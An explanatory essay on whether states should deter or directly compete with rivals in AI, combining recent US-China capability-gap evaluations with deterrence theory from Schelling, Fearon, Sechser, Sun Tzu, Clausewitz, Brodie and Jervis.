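# Deterrence and Direct Contest in the Competition over AI Capabilities

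## The choice between deterring a rival and competing with it

A state that fears a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has two main ways to act against the rival: deterrence and direct contest. Deterrence means persuading the rival not to act by making it expect that acting would fail or do it more harm than good. Direct contest means getting a result without the rival's consent, by advancing faster, denying the rival what it needs or disabling what it has. Companies that build AI face a milder form of this choice with each other.

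Suppose that a government learns from its intelligence service that a rival state will probably have far stronger AI than its own within two years. The rival has attacked nobody and may not plan to. The government has six broad options:

- It can accept the rival's lead and adapt. The United States did not go to war over the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949.
- It can agree limits with the rival, for example on the tests that a system must pass before either side deploys it, and on inspections to check.
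- It can deter the rival, by threatening a harm that will follow if the project goes ahead or by convincing the rival that the project will fail.
- It can outrun the rival by building stronger systems sooner.
- It can deny the rival inputs, above all advanced chips.
- It can disable what the rival has built, by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing.

Opponents of Iran's nuclear programme tried most of the measures on this list within twenty years: sanctions, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked centrifuges, a negotiated agreement in 2015, repeated threats and, in 2025, air strikes.

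Outrunning, denying and disabling are forms of direct contest. Accepting and agreeing belong to neither approach, although a government with no other option will probably not get good terms. Deterrence differs from direct contest in that it does not work on a rival that does not care. A threat fails if the rival ignores it and goes ahead, but a chip embargo still leaves an indifferent rival without the chips. The economist Thomas Schelling drew the same line between coercion, which works on a rival's choice, and brute force, which takes or destroys a thing whatever the rival chooses. Coercion includes both deterrence and compellence, which aims to make a rival do something or undo something it has done.

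One act can both deter a rival and weaken it. A government that destroys a rival's data centre reduces the rival's computing capacity and warns it that the next one may be destroyed too. The proposed regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any bid for sole dominance in AI, depends more on the warning than on the damage.

Deterrence works only if the rival knows which act will bring punishment, believes the threat, and expects to be left alone if it holds back. In AI the act is usually research, which goes on every day in offices and rented data centres, so it is hard even to specify which step is forbidden. Direct contest does not depend on these conditions, but a rival that sees itself losing may respond in kind or strike while it still can.

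How much a government will risk depends on how capable it expects AI to become. The gravest fears concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Present systems already raise the problem on a smaller scale, since a state whose models find software flaws months before its rival's models do has an edge in cyber operations until the rival catches up. What the rivals want, who makes the AI and how far apart the rivals are in capability largely determine when deterrence or competition works, for whom and at what risk.

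### What the rivals compete for

The most visible object of the competition is the frontier model, a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest current capability. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, need very large numbers of advanced chips and the electricity to run them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But the leading US laboratories have roughly 16 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts, even counting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap electricity helps China run less efficient hardware, but that China is limited by its shortage of advanced chips and memory, which electricity does not make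 up for.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, which makes weights worth stealing. Most US developers keep their weights closed and sell access through an interface they control, while most leading Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download, run and modify. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and share copies, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. A rival also cannot disable the model by destroying a data centre.

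The competition extends to which models businesses use. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation firm Vals AI asked seven US and Chinese models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. The site cost $48.99 to build with Fable 5, from the US developer Anthropic, $11.91 with Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. US developers also offer low prices, as OpenAI's budget model built the site for $4.35. Still, Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have all adopted Chinese models, and the San Francisco start-up Polsia cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Polsia's founder would prefer Anthropic's models if cost did not matter.

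Armed forces want AI for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. They do most of this work in secret, and the best public evidence comes from the cyber tests that governments run on commercial models.

Qian criticizes US debate for treating talent, electricity, data, sales and the spread of AI through the economy as one race, so that a Chinese lead in any of them is mistaken for a lead at the frontier. Her criticism is fair if the fear is a sudden leap in capability. But a government that worries more about dependence on foreign software has good reason to watch sales and adoption in their own right.

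### Who competes

The main state competitors are the United States and China, and they act through laws, money and force. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, justified the hurry by saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China". The plan directs a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. According to its parent agency, NIST, CAISI must also assess the state of international AI competition.

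Private developers build the systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. 80,000 Hours divides Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. It puts the combined revenue of the six leading Chinese AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's.

A state can therefore make threats over AI systems that companies build. If China threatened US data centres, companies and their shareholders would bear the risk, and Washington would have to decide whether to treat an attack on the data centres as an attack on the country. The division between governments and companies also weakens deterrence because a threat against Beijing can stop a Chinese laboratory only if Beijing is able and willing to stop it. Governments and companies sometimes disagree. El Financiero reported in October 2026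 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had backed some form of slowdown after a run of incidents in which AI systems behaved unpredictably, while neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed ready for one. Companies do not always support their own country's strategy either. A US ban on Chinese models, which the same article treats as a real possibility, would hurt the US firms that have come to rely on them.

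### How far apart they are

Evaluators usually measure the gap between leading and trailing models in months, by counting the time from when the leaders first reached a score to when a trailing model matched it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2, three days after Kimi K2.6. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, so the lag between a single pair of models is a rough estimate, and averages are more reliable.

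The gap between Chinese and US models overlaps with the gap between open and closed models because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI found, in data through December 2025, that every model at the very front of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives later estimates with their dates, and CAISI and AISI have published their own.

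| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight against the best models | about 3 months |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese against US models since 2023, ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models, five fields | about 8 months |
| 29 May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models since January, ECI | 4 months on average |
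| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| 16 October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The rows cover different models and skills, so the last column can't be read as a trend. AISI's figures for cyber tasks are comparable with each other, and they show the lag narrowing by July 2026 from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are Zhipu's models.

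Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails US models depend on the tests used. On the tests DeepSeek selected and reported, the model matched US systems about two months old. CAISI committed to its own set of tests in advance, including some that are not public, and found that the model matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI uses a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving the same task are more than ten times higher. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but AISI's results also put the model well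 over two months behind. It trailed by five months on AISI's short cyber tasks, and on a long simulated attack it did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier.

The gap between two models can look small in scores even when it looks large in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 3 points on one mathematics contest (97 percent against 100) and by 34 points on a test of rewriting software in another programming language (44 against 78). The leading models' scores are close together on easy tests because no model can score above 100 percent.

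The sharpest dispute followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On the comparison site Arena, the model beat the best US models in front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that visitors see. The next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the British and US testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that asked for working attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, the best models managed to run their own code on the target in 20, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers called these results preliminary, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The results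 still show that a model can lead in one commercially useful skill and trail badly in one that matters to armed forces. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so a trailing model can still be dangerous.

Published lags probably understate the US lead, because US developers often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. A ChinaTalk article adds about two months for this, which is its author's own estimate. The article also considers how far behind China would be without US work to follow. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that the difference in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese laboratories recover about half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk concedes that evidence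 for the effect of distillation is scarce.

By late November 2026 the gap between US and Chinese models seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, which accounts for some of the difference. The article's headline gap of up to nine months is a projection that depends on tighter US rules for renting out chips and better defences against distillation.

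Whether any of these leads is large enough depends on what a government wants to do with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as they lead China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer.

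## How coercion differs from force, and how often threats work

Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) is the standard account of the difference between brute force and coercion. In the opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling points out that a strong enough country need not bargain for everything it wants. It can seize land, expel an army or disarm an enemy regardless of the enemy's wishes. Hurting people, by contrast, gains the attacker nothing directly. Bombing a city helps the attacker only if someone changes a decision to prevent the next raid.

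Force succeeds when a country uses it, but the power to hurt works best when the country holds it in reserve, because the victim gives in to avoid harm that is still to come. The victim must also be able to escape the harm by complying, since someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. Finally, complying must be less bad for the victim than the harm, so threats fail against an opponent who values the disputed thing above everything the coercer could destroy.

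Two countries can ruin each other even though at most one of their armies can overpower the other. In Schelling's time, the United States threatened to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union attacked. Carrying out that threat would have killed a hundred million people without stopping the attack, so the threat was useful only if it kept Soviet leaders from attacking.

Brute force can only achieve what needs no cooperation from the other side. In Schelling's example, a police officer can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail, the officer uses a painful hold that eases as long as the man keeps walking. Similarly, a state can wreck a rival's data centre by force, but force alone cannot make the rival admit inspectors, share safety research or keep a promise to slow down AI development.

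Whether an act is force or coercion often depends on its purpose. Schelling gives the example of Verdun, where the Germans killed French soldiers in enormous numbers in 1916. He writes that this was force if they meant to use up the French army, and coercion if they meant to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that France would give up.

### Deterrence and compellence

In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling uses the example of two drivers to separate deterrence from compellence, a word he coined because English had no good opposite for "deterrence". A driver who parks across a road makes a deterrent threat. He can wait, and any collision is the other driver's decision. A driver who wants to compel a parked car to move has a harder task, because he must drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop in time and only the other driver can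 prevent the crash.

Compellence is harder than deterrence for several reasons. A deterrent threat needs no deadline because it is carried out only if the other side crosses the line. A compellent threat does need one, since without it the other side can delay indefinitely, but a deadline that is too short makes compliance impossible. The demand can also be less clear, because "stop where you are" is easy to understand, while "go back" leaves open how far. A deterrer shows good faith every day that it does not attack, whereas a compeller has to promise in advance that it will not make a second demand. Giving in to a compellent threat is also more humiliating because everyone can see it. The Soviet Union could always claim that it had never meant to invade Western Europe, but it could not claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

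Schelling adds that a threat meant to stop something the opponent is already doing is much like compellence. The rivals in AI are already training frontier models, so a government that threatens to punish further progress may call its policy deterrence, but it still has to say by when the rival must halt, how much research is too much, and why no further demand will follow. It also has to decide whether to demand particular acts or results. Schelling warns that results are open to interpretation, and "slow down" is a demand for a result. Whether a laboratory makes a breakthrough would not show whether it had complied.

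The threat must also persuade people who have the power to give in. Schelling notes that changing some officials' minds may not be enough to coerce a government, because those officials may lack that power.

### What a threat needs in order to work

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that an act will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces the rival that retaliation will outweigh the gains even if the act succeeds. A company that guards its model weights so well that thieves stop trying has deterred them by denial, while a government that promises sanctions against any state behind such a theft is trying to deter by punishment.

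Threats of denial are usually more credible than threats of punishment. A state under attack will almost always defend itself if it can, whereas punishing the theft of model weights hurts the punisher too and does not bring the weights back. But denial requires strong defenses, while a state can punish an act it could not have stopped.

Either kind of threat needs clear communication, credibility, capability and an assurance that the rival will be spared if it complies. Capability means that the state can carry out the threat and that doing so would harm something the rival values. Credibility is often the hardest of the four to establish. Schelling observes that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted they would defend France.

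States can make a threat more credible by giving up their own option to back down. A commander who burns the bridge behind his troops leaves them no choice but to fight, and an attacker who sees it burning has to take that into account. The threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener as well, as when a pedestrian stops a truck by stepping in front of it.

The political scientist Erica Lonergan argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) that AI complicates each condition. In her account, the secrecy around AI systems makes it hard to show what they can do, and nobody can state a clear threat against a future system whose features and warning signs are unknown. Handing military decisions to AI systems might make a threat more credible, because no official could back down out of fear. But it would also weaken assurance,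 as would very fast retaliation, because the rival could not be sure that anyone would be able to call off the punishment.

Lonergan therefore thinks deterring particular uses of AI is more realistic than deterring its development, and compares the problem to cyber operations, where states have failed to deter hacking in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks. Reliable AI analysis could even help deterrence by giving each side a more accurate picture of the other's strength and intentions. But it does little for a government whose main fear is that its rival will develop a stronger system.

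### Why rivals fight when both would lose by it

A war that follows a failed threat usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why the two sides don't make the deal, and showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause losses worth c to A and d to B. A therefore expects to get p − c from war, and B expects to get 1 − p − d. Both would do better with any settlement that gives A a share between p − c and p + d. If p is 0.6, c is 0.1 and d is 0.15, A prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and B prefers conceding any share below 0.75. The width of this range is c + d, so the range of possible deals grows as the expected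 losses from war increase.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states may still fail to agree. One is private information, which each side has a reason to misrepresent. Suppose B wrongly thinks A has only a 0.3 probability of winning. B will then concede at most 0.45, less than the 0.5 A can expect from fighting. A could tell B how strong it is, but a weak state would make the same claim to get a better deal, so B has little reason to believe A.

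The other reason is a commitment problem, meaning that a state cannot bind itself to a promise it will later want to break. Suppose both sides know A's chance of winning is 0.6 today and will fall to 0.2 in two years, because B's AI is improving faster. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.5. If it waits, B will by then concede at most 0.35. B would promise A a permanent share of 0.5, since war today would leave B with 0.25. But once B is stronger it can demand more, and no court can enforce its promise. If A would gain little in the meantime, it does better to attack now, even though neither side is mistaken about anything.

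In this simple version, A prefers to attack when the expected fall in its chance of winning exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. In the example, the fall is 0.4 and the costs are 0.25. This is the main way a fast-moving technology makes bargaining harder. If the same shift took forty years, the fall in any one year would be smaller than the costs, and A could keep renegotiating. The means of attack also matters. Even a very large shift might not justify a nuclear war, because its costs are so high, but much smaller shifts would be worth acting on if A could use low-cost sabotage that the rival could not easily answer.

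Fast progress also increases private information. Developers often keep their best models in-house, and an intelligence estimate of a rival's capability may be out of date before it reaches a minister. Both sides can then believe they are ahead.

A forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, concludes that commitment problems matter most and that they contribute to a significant risk of one side attacking first. The risk depends on how far AI would shift the balance of power. If the stronger AI gives its owner only a modest advantage, its rival's chances of winning a war may never fall by more than the cost of fighting.

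Fearon also considered a third explanation, that some prizes, such as a holy city, cannot be divided. Superintelligence can look indivisible if only one state can reach it first. Fearon gave this explanation less weight because states usually have several things to trade and could even draw lots. AI rivals could likewise share access to a system, its profits, or the right to veto its use. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. The loser of a draw could still go to war, so the difficulty is getting states to honor the result.

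*The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, adds the costs of peace to the list. Deterring a rival year after year can cost more than a war that would end the rivalry. A long AI race could raise this cost, because each side has to keep buying chips and building defences to maintain its position.

### Cases on the border

Suppose one state stops all sales of advanced chips to another. If it says nothing about when sales will resume, the embargo is direct contest. If it offers to resume sales once the rival admits inspectors, the same embargo becomes compellence. In June 1945, for example, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley in Italy, which it had occupied against Allied plans. The French depended on the supplies and gave way. Truman wanted the valley cleared and had no interest in a weaker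 French army, so his offer was believable. By contrast, if a state imposing a chip embargo prefers the rival's chip shortage to any concession, the rival will probably guess this, ignore the stated condition and build its own chip industry.

A blockade can also coerce a rival over something the blockade does not directly affect. The American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 placed warships where Soviet ships would have to turn back or risk a clash, but it could not remove the missiles already on the island. Schelling calls the quarantine a compellent threat with some of the static qualities of a deterrent one, because once the ships were in place the Americans could wait.

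A strike that disables one plant works as a threat to the remaining plants only if the attacker could hit them too and has told the rival what it must do to save them. An attacker that destroys every plant at once has nothing left to threaten. The rival may misread a single strike as the start of a campaign to destroy everything, in which case hiding its remaining plants or striking back will look better than complying.

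The same strike can also coerce some people and not others. German bombs frightened Londoners in 1940, but Schelling notes that to Churchill they mainly meant disrupted transport and people late for work. A strike on a data centre might scare investors out of a project while the government behind it considers only the lost computing power.

Defence is the hardest case to classify. A perfect defence would stop an attack without any threat, so it belongs to direct contest. But if the rival knows how good the defence is and therefore does not attack, the defence has deterred it by denial. A defence can have one effect without the other when the rival misjudges it. An excellent defence that nobody knows about still blocks the attack, and a weak one that looks strong can still deter it. Schelling distinguishes pure defence, which can stop an attacker, from deterrent defence, which cannot but can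 make the attack too painful to be worthwhile. One of his examples of a weaker side making an attacker suffer is Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union. In computer security, fixing a flaw before the rival finds it is pure defence, while making every intrusion slow and expensive is closer to deterrent defence.

### How often threats have worked

Schelling argued mostly from examples. The political scientist Todd Sechser later compiled a dataset of compellence cases. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) notes that between 1960 and 2006 political science journals published 152 articles on security with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

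Sechser's dataset contains 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another make a material change to the status quo and threatened to use force if it refused. It leaves out threats made during a war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and cases where the challenger had already seized what it wanted. Sechser counts a threat as a success if the target met the main substance of the demands without being forced to. The demand that Iraq leave Kuwait counts as a failure because Saddam Hussein rejected it and an army had to drive his troops out in 1991. The targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes.

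| Threats in the dataset | Full compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87 of 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger had the larger military budget | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger had the smaller military budget | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons, target did not | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilized or showed its forces | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
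| Challenger did not | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |

The stronger challengers did worse. Sechser argues elsewhere that a target has more reason to stand firm against a powerful challenger, because yielding would damage the target's reputation in later disputes. This fits the condition of assurance, since a strong state that gets one concession can easily come back for another. Another possible reason is that weak states make threats only when they have a good chance of success. The table compares one factor at a time, so it cannot separate these explanations.

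Threats backed by visible military moves succeeded four times as often as threats without them. This is the clearest support in the data for the idea that a state should show it means what it says. But *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation, casts doubt on that idea and on several theories of costly signals and assurances. It uses more than 124,000 archival documents to list every compellent mobilization and verbal threat by a US president since 1970. Its results may not apply to weaker challengers, because it covers only the United States, a very powerful country.

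Nuclear weapons are the most extreme test of whether a large advantage in destructive power makes threats work. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, used the same 210 episodes and found that states with nuclear weapons had no more success with compellent threats than other states, even against opponents without them. They give several reasons. Nuclear weapons are a poor way to seize a disputed city or territory because they may destroy it. Using them would also do the attacker serious diplomatic and economic harm. A state that demands a change rarely has its own survival at stake, so the target doubts that it would accept that harm. Britain's nuclear weapons did not make Egypt reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, and China's did not make Vietnam leave Cambodia in 1979.

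Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, by contrast, found in 2009 that states with nuclear weapons tend to win crises more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the international crises in that study's dataset contain no coercive threat. The dataset also counts the Gulf War as an American victory, although the threat that preceded the war had failed. The objection is strong if the question is whether threats work, but a nuclear state may also care about winning a war after a threat fails.

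Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, take a middle position, putting the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent. They expect a large advantage in the nuclear damage a state can inflict to help if its adversary did not consider nuclear forces when it first decided to enter the crisis. Whichever position is right, a huge advantage in destructive power has produced few concessions.

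A state with far better AI-enabled cyber capabilities can do a little damage, stop, and do more later, so its threats may be easier to believe than a nuclear threat to destroy a city. But the weaker state still has to trust that one concession will be enough, and the larger the lead, the less reason it has to do so.

Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), the main study of coercion by air power, examined strategic bombing campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War. Pape concluded that punishment, which targets civilians, rarely gets governments to give in, and that denial, which stops the enemy's army from achieving its aims, works better. He argued that American bombing in Vietnam failed from 1965 to 1968 because the guerrilla war in the South needed few supplies. It worked better in 1972, when the North was fighting a conventional offensive with supply lines that bombers could cut.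 If the pattern holds for AI, a threat to make a rival's project fail should work better than a threat to hurt the rival's economy in return. Pape's cases are few and involve bombing during wars, so they are weaker evidence about threats made in peacetime.

### Why successful deterrence is hard to count

Deterrence seems to succeed more often than compellence. Sechser cites two studies of threats meant to protect a third country. Paul Huth found that these threats worked about 59 percent of the time, and Vesna Danilovic found that they worked 50 percent of the time among great powers. Both rates are above the 41.4 percent for compellence, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative because states make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

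A more basic problem is that successful deterrence leaves nothing to observe. If a state threatens its neighbour and the neighbour does not invade, either the threat worked or the neighbour never meant to invade. Lebow and Stein (1990) criticized two leading studies of deterrence, arguing that researchers cannot easily identify successes or know what a would-be attacker intended. Counting threats against attacks that nobody was planning as successes makes deterrence look more effective than it is. Compellence is easier to check because the target has to do something it was not already doing. Sechser knows of no case in his data where the target had already intended to give up what the challenger demanded.

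The two sides may disagree about whether a threat is meant to deter or to compel. American threats against China over Taiwan in the 1950s were deterrence if Taiwan's separation was the status quo. Lebow and Stein argued that, from Beijing's side, they were an attempt to make China accept the division of its own territory. Sechser avoids the dispute by counting only threats that demand a material change. This makes his numbers consistent but doesn't settle which side was right.

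Counting only crises distorts the record in the opposite direction. The most successful deterrent threats never lead to a crisis, because nobody tests them. The states that do test a threat have often already decided that it is weak or that the prize is worth the risk. Fearon later showed that, because of this selection, a defender's alliance with a threatened country can go along with more failures of deterrence in the crises that do occur, since only the most determined challengers attack a country with allies.

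The same ambiguity will affect any threat over AI. If a government threatens to sabotage a rival's largest training run and the run never takes place, the rival may have been deterred, lacked enough chips, or decided that a smaller run would do. Only the rival's own records could show which, and a government that had backed down would have good reason to keep them secret.

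## Winning without fighting, before and after nuclear weapons

Strategists valued winning without battle long before anyone wrote a theory of deterrence. *The Art of War*, a Chinese treatise about 2,400 years old and traditionally credited to a general called Sun Tzu, ranks it above any victory in the field. Nuclear weapons made avoiding battle urgent, because no state could expect to survive an all-out war with a well-armed nuclear rival. But they also removed most of what Sun Tzu's ideal promised, which was that the winner would gain the enemy's country. Two states that can each destroy the other can avoid war, but neither can end the rivalry by force.

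### Sun Tzu's order of targets

The third chapter of Sun Tzu's *Art of War* begins with the claim that taking an enemy's country whole is better than shattering it, and that the same goes for an army, a regiment or a company. A commander who wins every battle therefore falls short of the highest skill, which is "breaking the enemy's resistance without fighting". The chapter ranks the things a commander can attack, from best to worst:

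1. the enemy's plans
2. the joining-up of the enemy's forces, which some translators read as the enemy's alliances
3. the enemy's army in the field
4. walled cities

Sieges come last because they are slow and can kill many of the attackers. The attackers need three months to build shelters and equipment and three more to pile up earth against the walls. An impatient general who storms the town early loses a third of his men and still fails to take it.

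Lionel Giles's 1910 translation of *The Art of War* uses "balk" for attacking the enemy's plans, but the Chinese verb is stronger. Giles explains in his note in *Attack by Stratagem* that it means an active policy, whereas "balk" might suggest waiting to foil one scheme after another.

Sun Tzu's advice also depends on how many troops a commander has relative to the enemy. With ten times the enemy's numbers he should surround them, and with five times he should attack. With equal numbers he can offer battle, and with far fewer he should flee. Sun Tzu's bloodless victory is partly coercion, because a surrounded army chooses to surrender, but keeping two enemy armies apart is direct contest.

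Deception gets the enemy into a hopeless position before he notices. In the opening chapter of *The Art of War*, Sun Tzu tells the commander to hold out bait, feign disorder, pretend to be weak so that the enemy grows arrogant, and appear where the enemy doesn't expect him. The commander must also avoid being deceived, because if he knows himself but not the enemy, he will suffer a defeat for every victory.

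### Clausewitz and the battle nobody fights

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz also thought that a commander could win without a battle, but he held that the prospect of battle still decides the outcome. In *On War* (1832), he gives the example of a detachment that cuts off a fleeing enemy, who surrenders because of the fight he expects. Similarly, troops who occupy an undefended province keep it only because the enemy expects to lose a battle for it. Clausewitz concludes that possible combats count as real ones because of their results.

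If two sides are very unequal, an estimate of their strength can replace the fight, and the weaker side gives way at once. Clausewitz compares the decision by arms to cash payment in a trade that runs on bills of exchange. Merchants may settle nearly everything with bills, but the bills have value only because someone could demand cash for them.

Clausewitz therefore distrusts commanders who try to win without bloodshed. Their method sacrifices less when it succeeds and does less harm when it fails, but it works only if the opponent has made the same choice. An opponent who wants a decisive battle can force one on an army that has been preparing for something else. He writes that very many generals ruined themselves this way, and warns against carrying a dress rapier when the enemy may take up a sharp sword.

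Sun Tzu and Clausewitz have more in common than this suggests. Sun Tzu's commander also counts troops before he acts, and Clausewitz accepts that many wars end before either side has disarmed the other, because success has come to look unlikely or to require too great a sacrifice. Frederick the Great of Prussia could never have overthrown the Austrian monarchy, but he held out for seven years until his enemies found that the war demanded more of them than they had expected and made peace. The two differ over where a commander should put his effort. Sun Tzu's commander works first on the enemy's plans and alliances and treats battle as third best, while Clausewitz's prepares for battle and regards every bloodless gain as something a lost battle could undo. For both, winning with little or no fighting usually depends on the stronger side being able to win a battle if one came.

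### What Brodie and Jervis thought nuclear weapons had changed

Bernard Brodie, an American strategist whom Zellen calls a pioneer of Clausewitz studies, saw within a year of Hiroshima that this assumption might no longer hold. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had called the atomic bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this is true only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation. An aggressor that must fear it gains little by destroying its rival's cities some hours or days before losing its own. Even if it won, it would suffer more destruction than any defeated nation in history. A good chance of retaliation is enough to deter it, or merely the belief that there is a good chance, because "the prediction is more important than the fact". As in Clausewitz, people act on the result they expect from a battle, but now they expect ruin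 for both sides.

Brodie concluded that the United States must above all ensure it could retaliate after an attack. He argued that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to avert them. He thought war was still possible. A state that alone had the bomb could attack without fear, and he thought a secret monopoly in a world that had agreed to ban the weapon would be one of the most disastrous situations imaginable.

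Brodie wanted nuclear forces that could retaliate devastatingly even after the enemy had struck first, an ability strategists came to call a secure second strike. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1959) disputed the popular belief that deterrence follows automatically once both sides can deliver nuclear weapons. To retaliate, a force has to operate safely in peacetime, survive the first strike, receive the order to fire, reach the enemy's territory, get past enemy defences and destroy its targets. A failure at any step could leave the attacker unharmed.

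Two states are in mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each has a secure second strike against the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis worked out the consequences of MAD in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Thirty years later, Gavin and other scholars reassessed the book in *Book Review Roundtable*, and Jervis replied. One contributor, Charles Glaser, explains why a rich state can usually keep its second strike. A modern society depends on somewhere between tens and a few hundred targets, and in the Cold War each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. If 100 warheads could destroy the attacker's society, a first strike must eliminate more than 99 percent of such a force. If only half of the surviving warheads would get through, it must still eliminate more than 98 percent.

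Jervis calls mutual assured destruction (MAD) a fact rather than a policy, because a state cannot escape it by writing a different war plan. He expects that if both superpowers understand this, they will stay at peace, have few crises, and have little interest in pressing advantages to the limit, and that political outcomes will depend little on who has more weapons.

*The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) explains why nobody could win an all-out nuclear war. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than they would have been under the Nazis, so it made sense for them to fight. An all-out nuclear war would leave a state worse off than before, and worse off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid the war. Fearon's bargaining model can show this in numbers. If the prize is worth 1, the chance of winning is 100 percent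 and the cost of the war is 5, fighting gives the winner 1 − 5 = −4, while surrendering the whole prize gives it 0.

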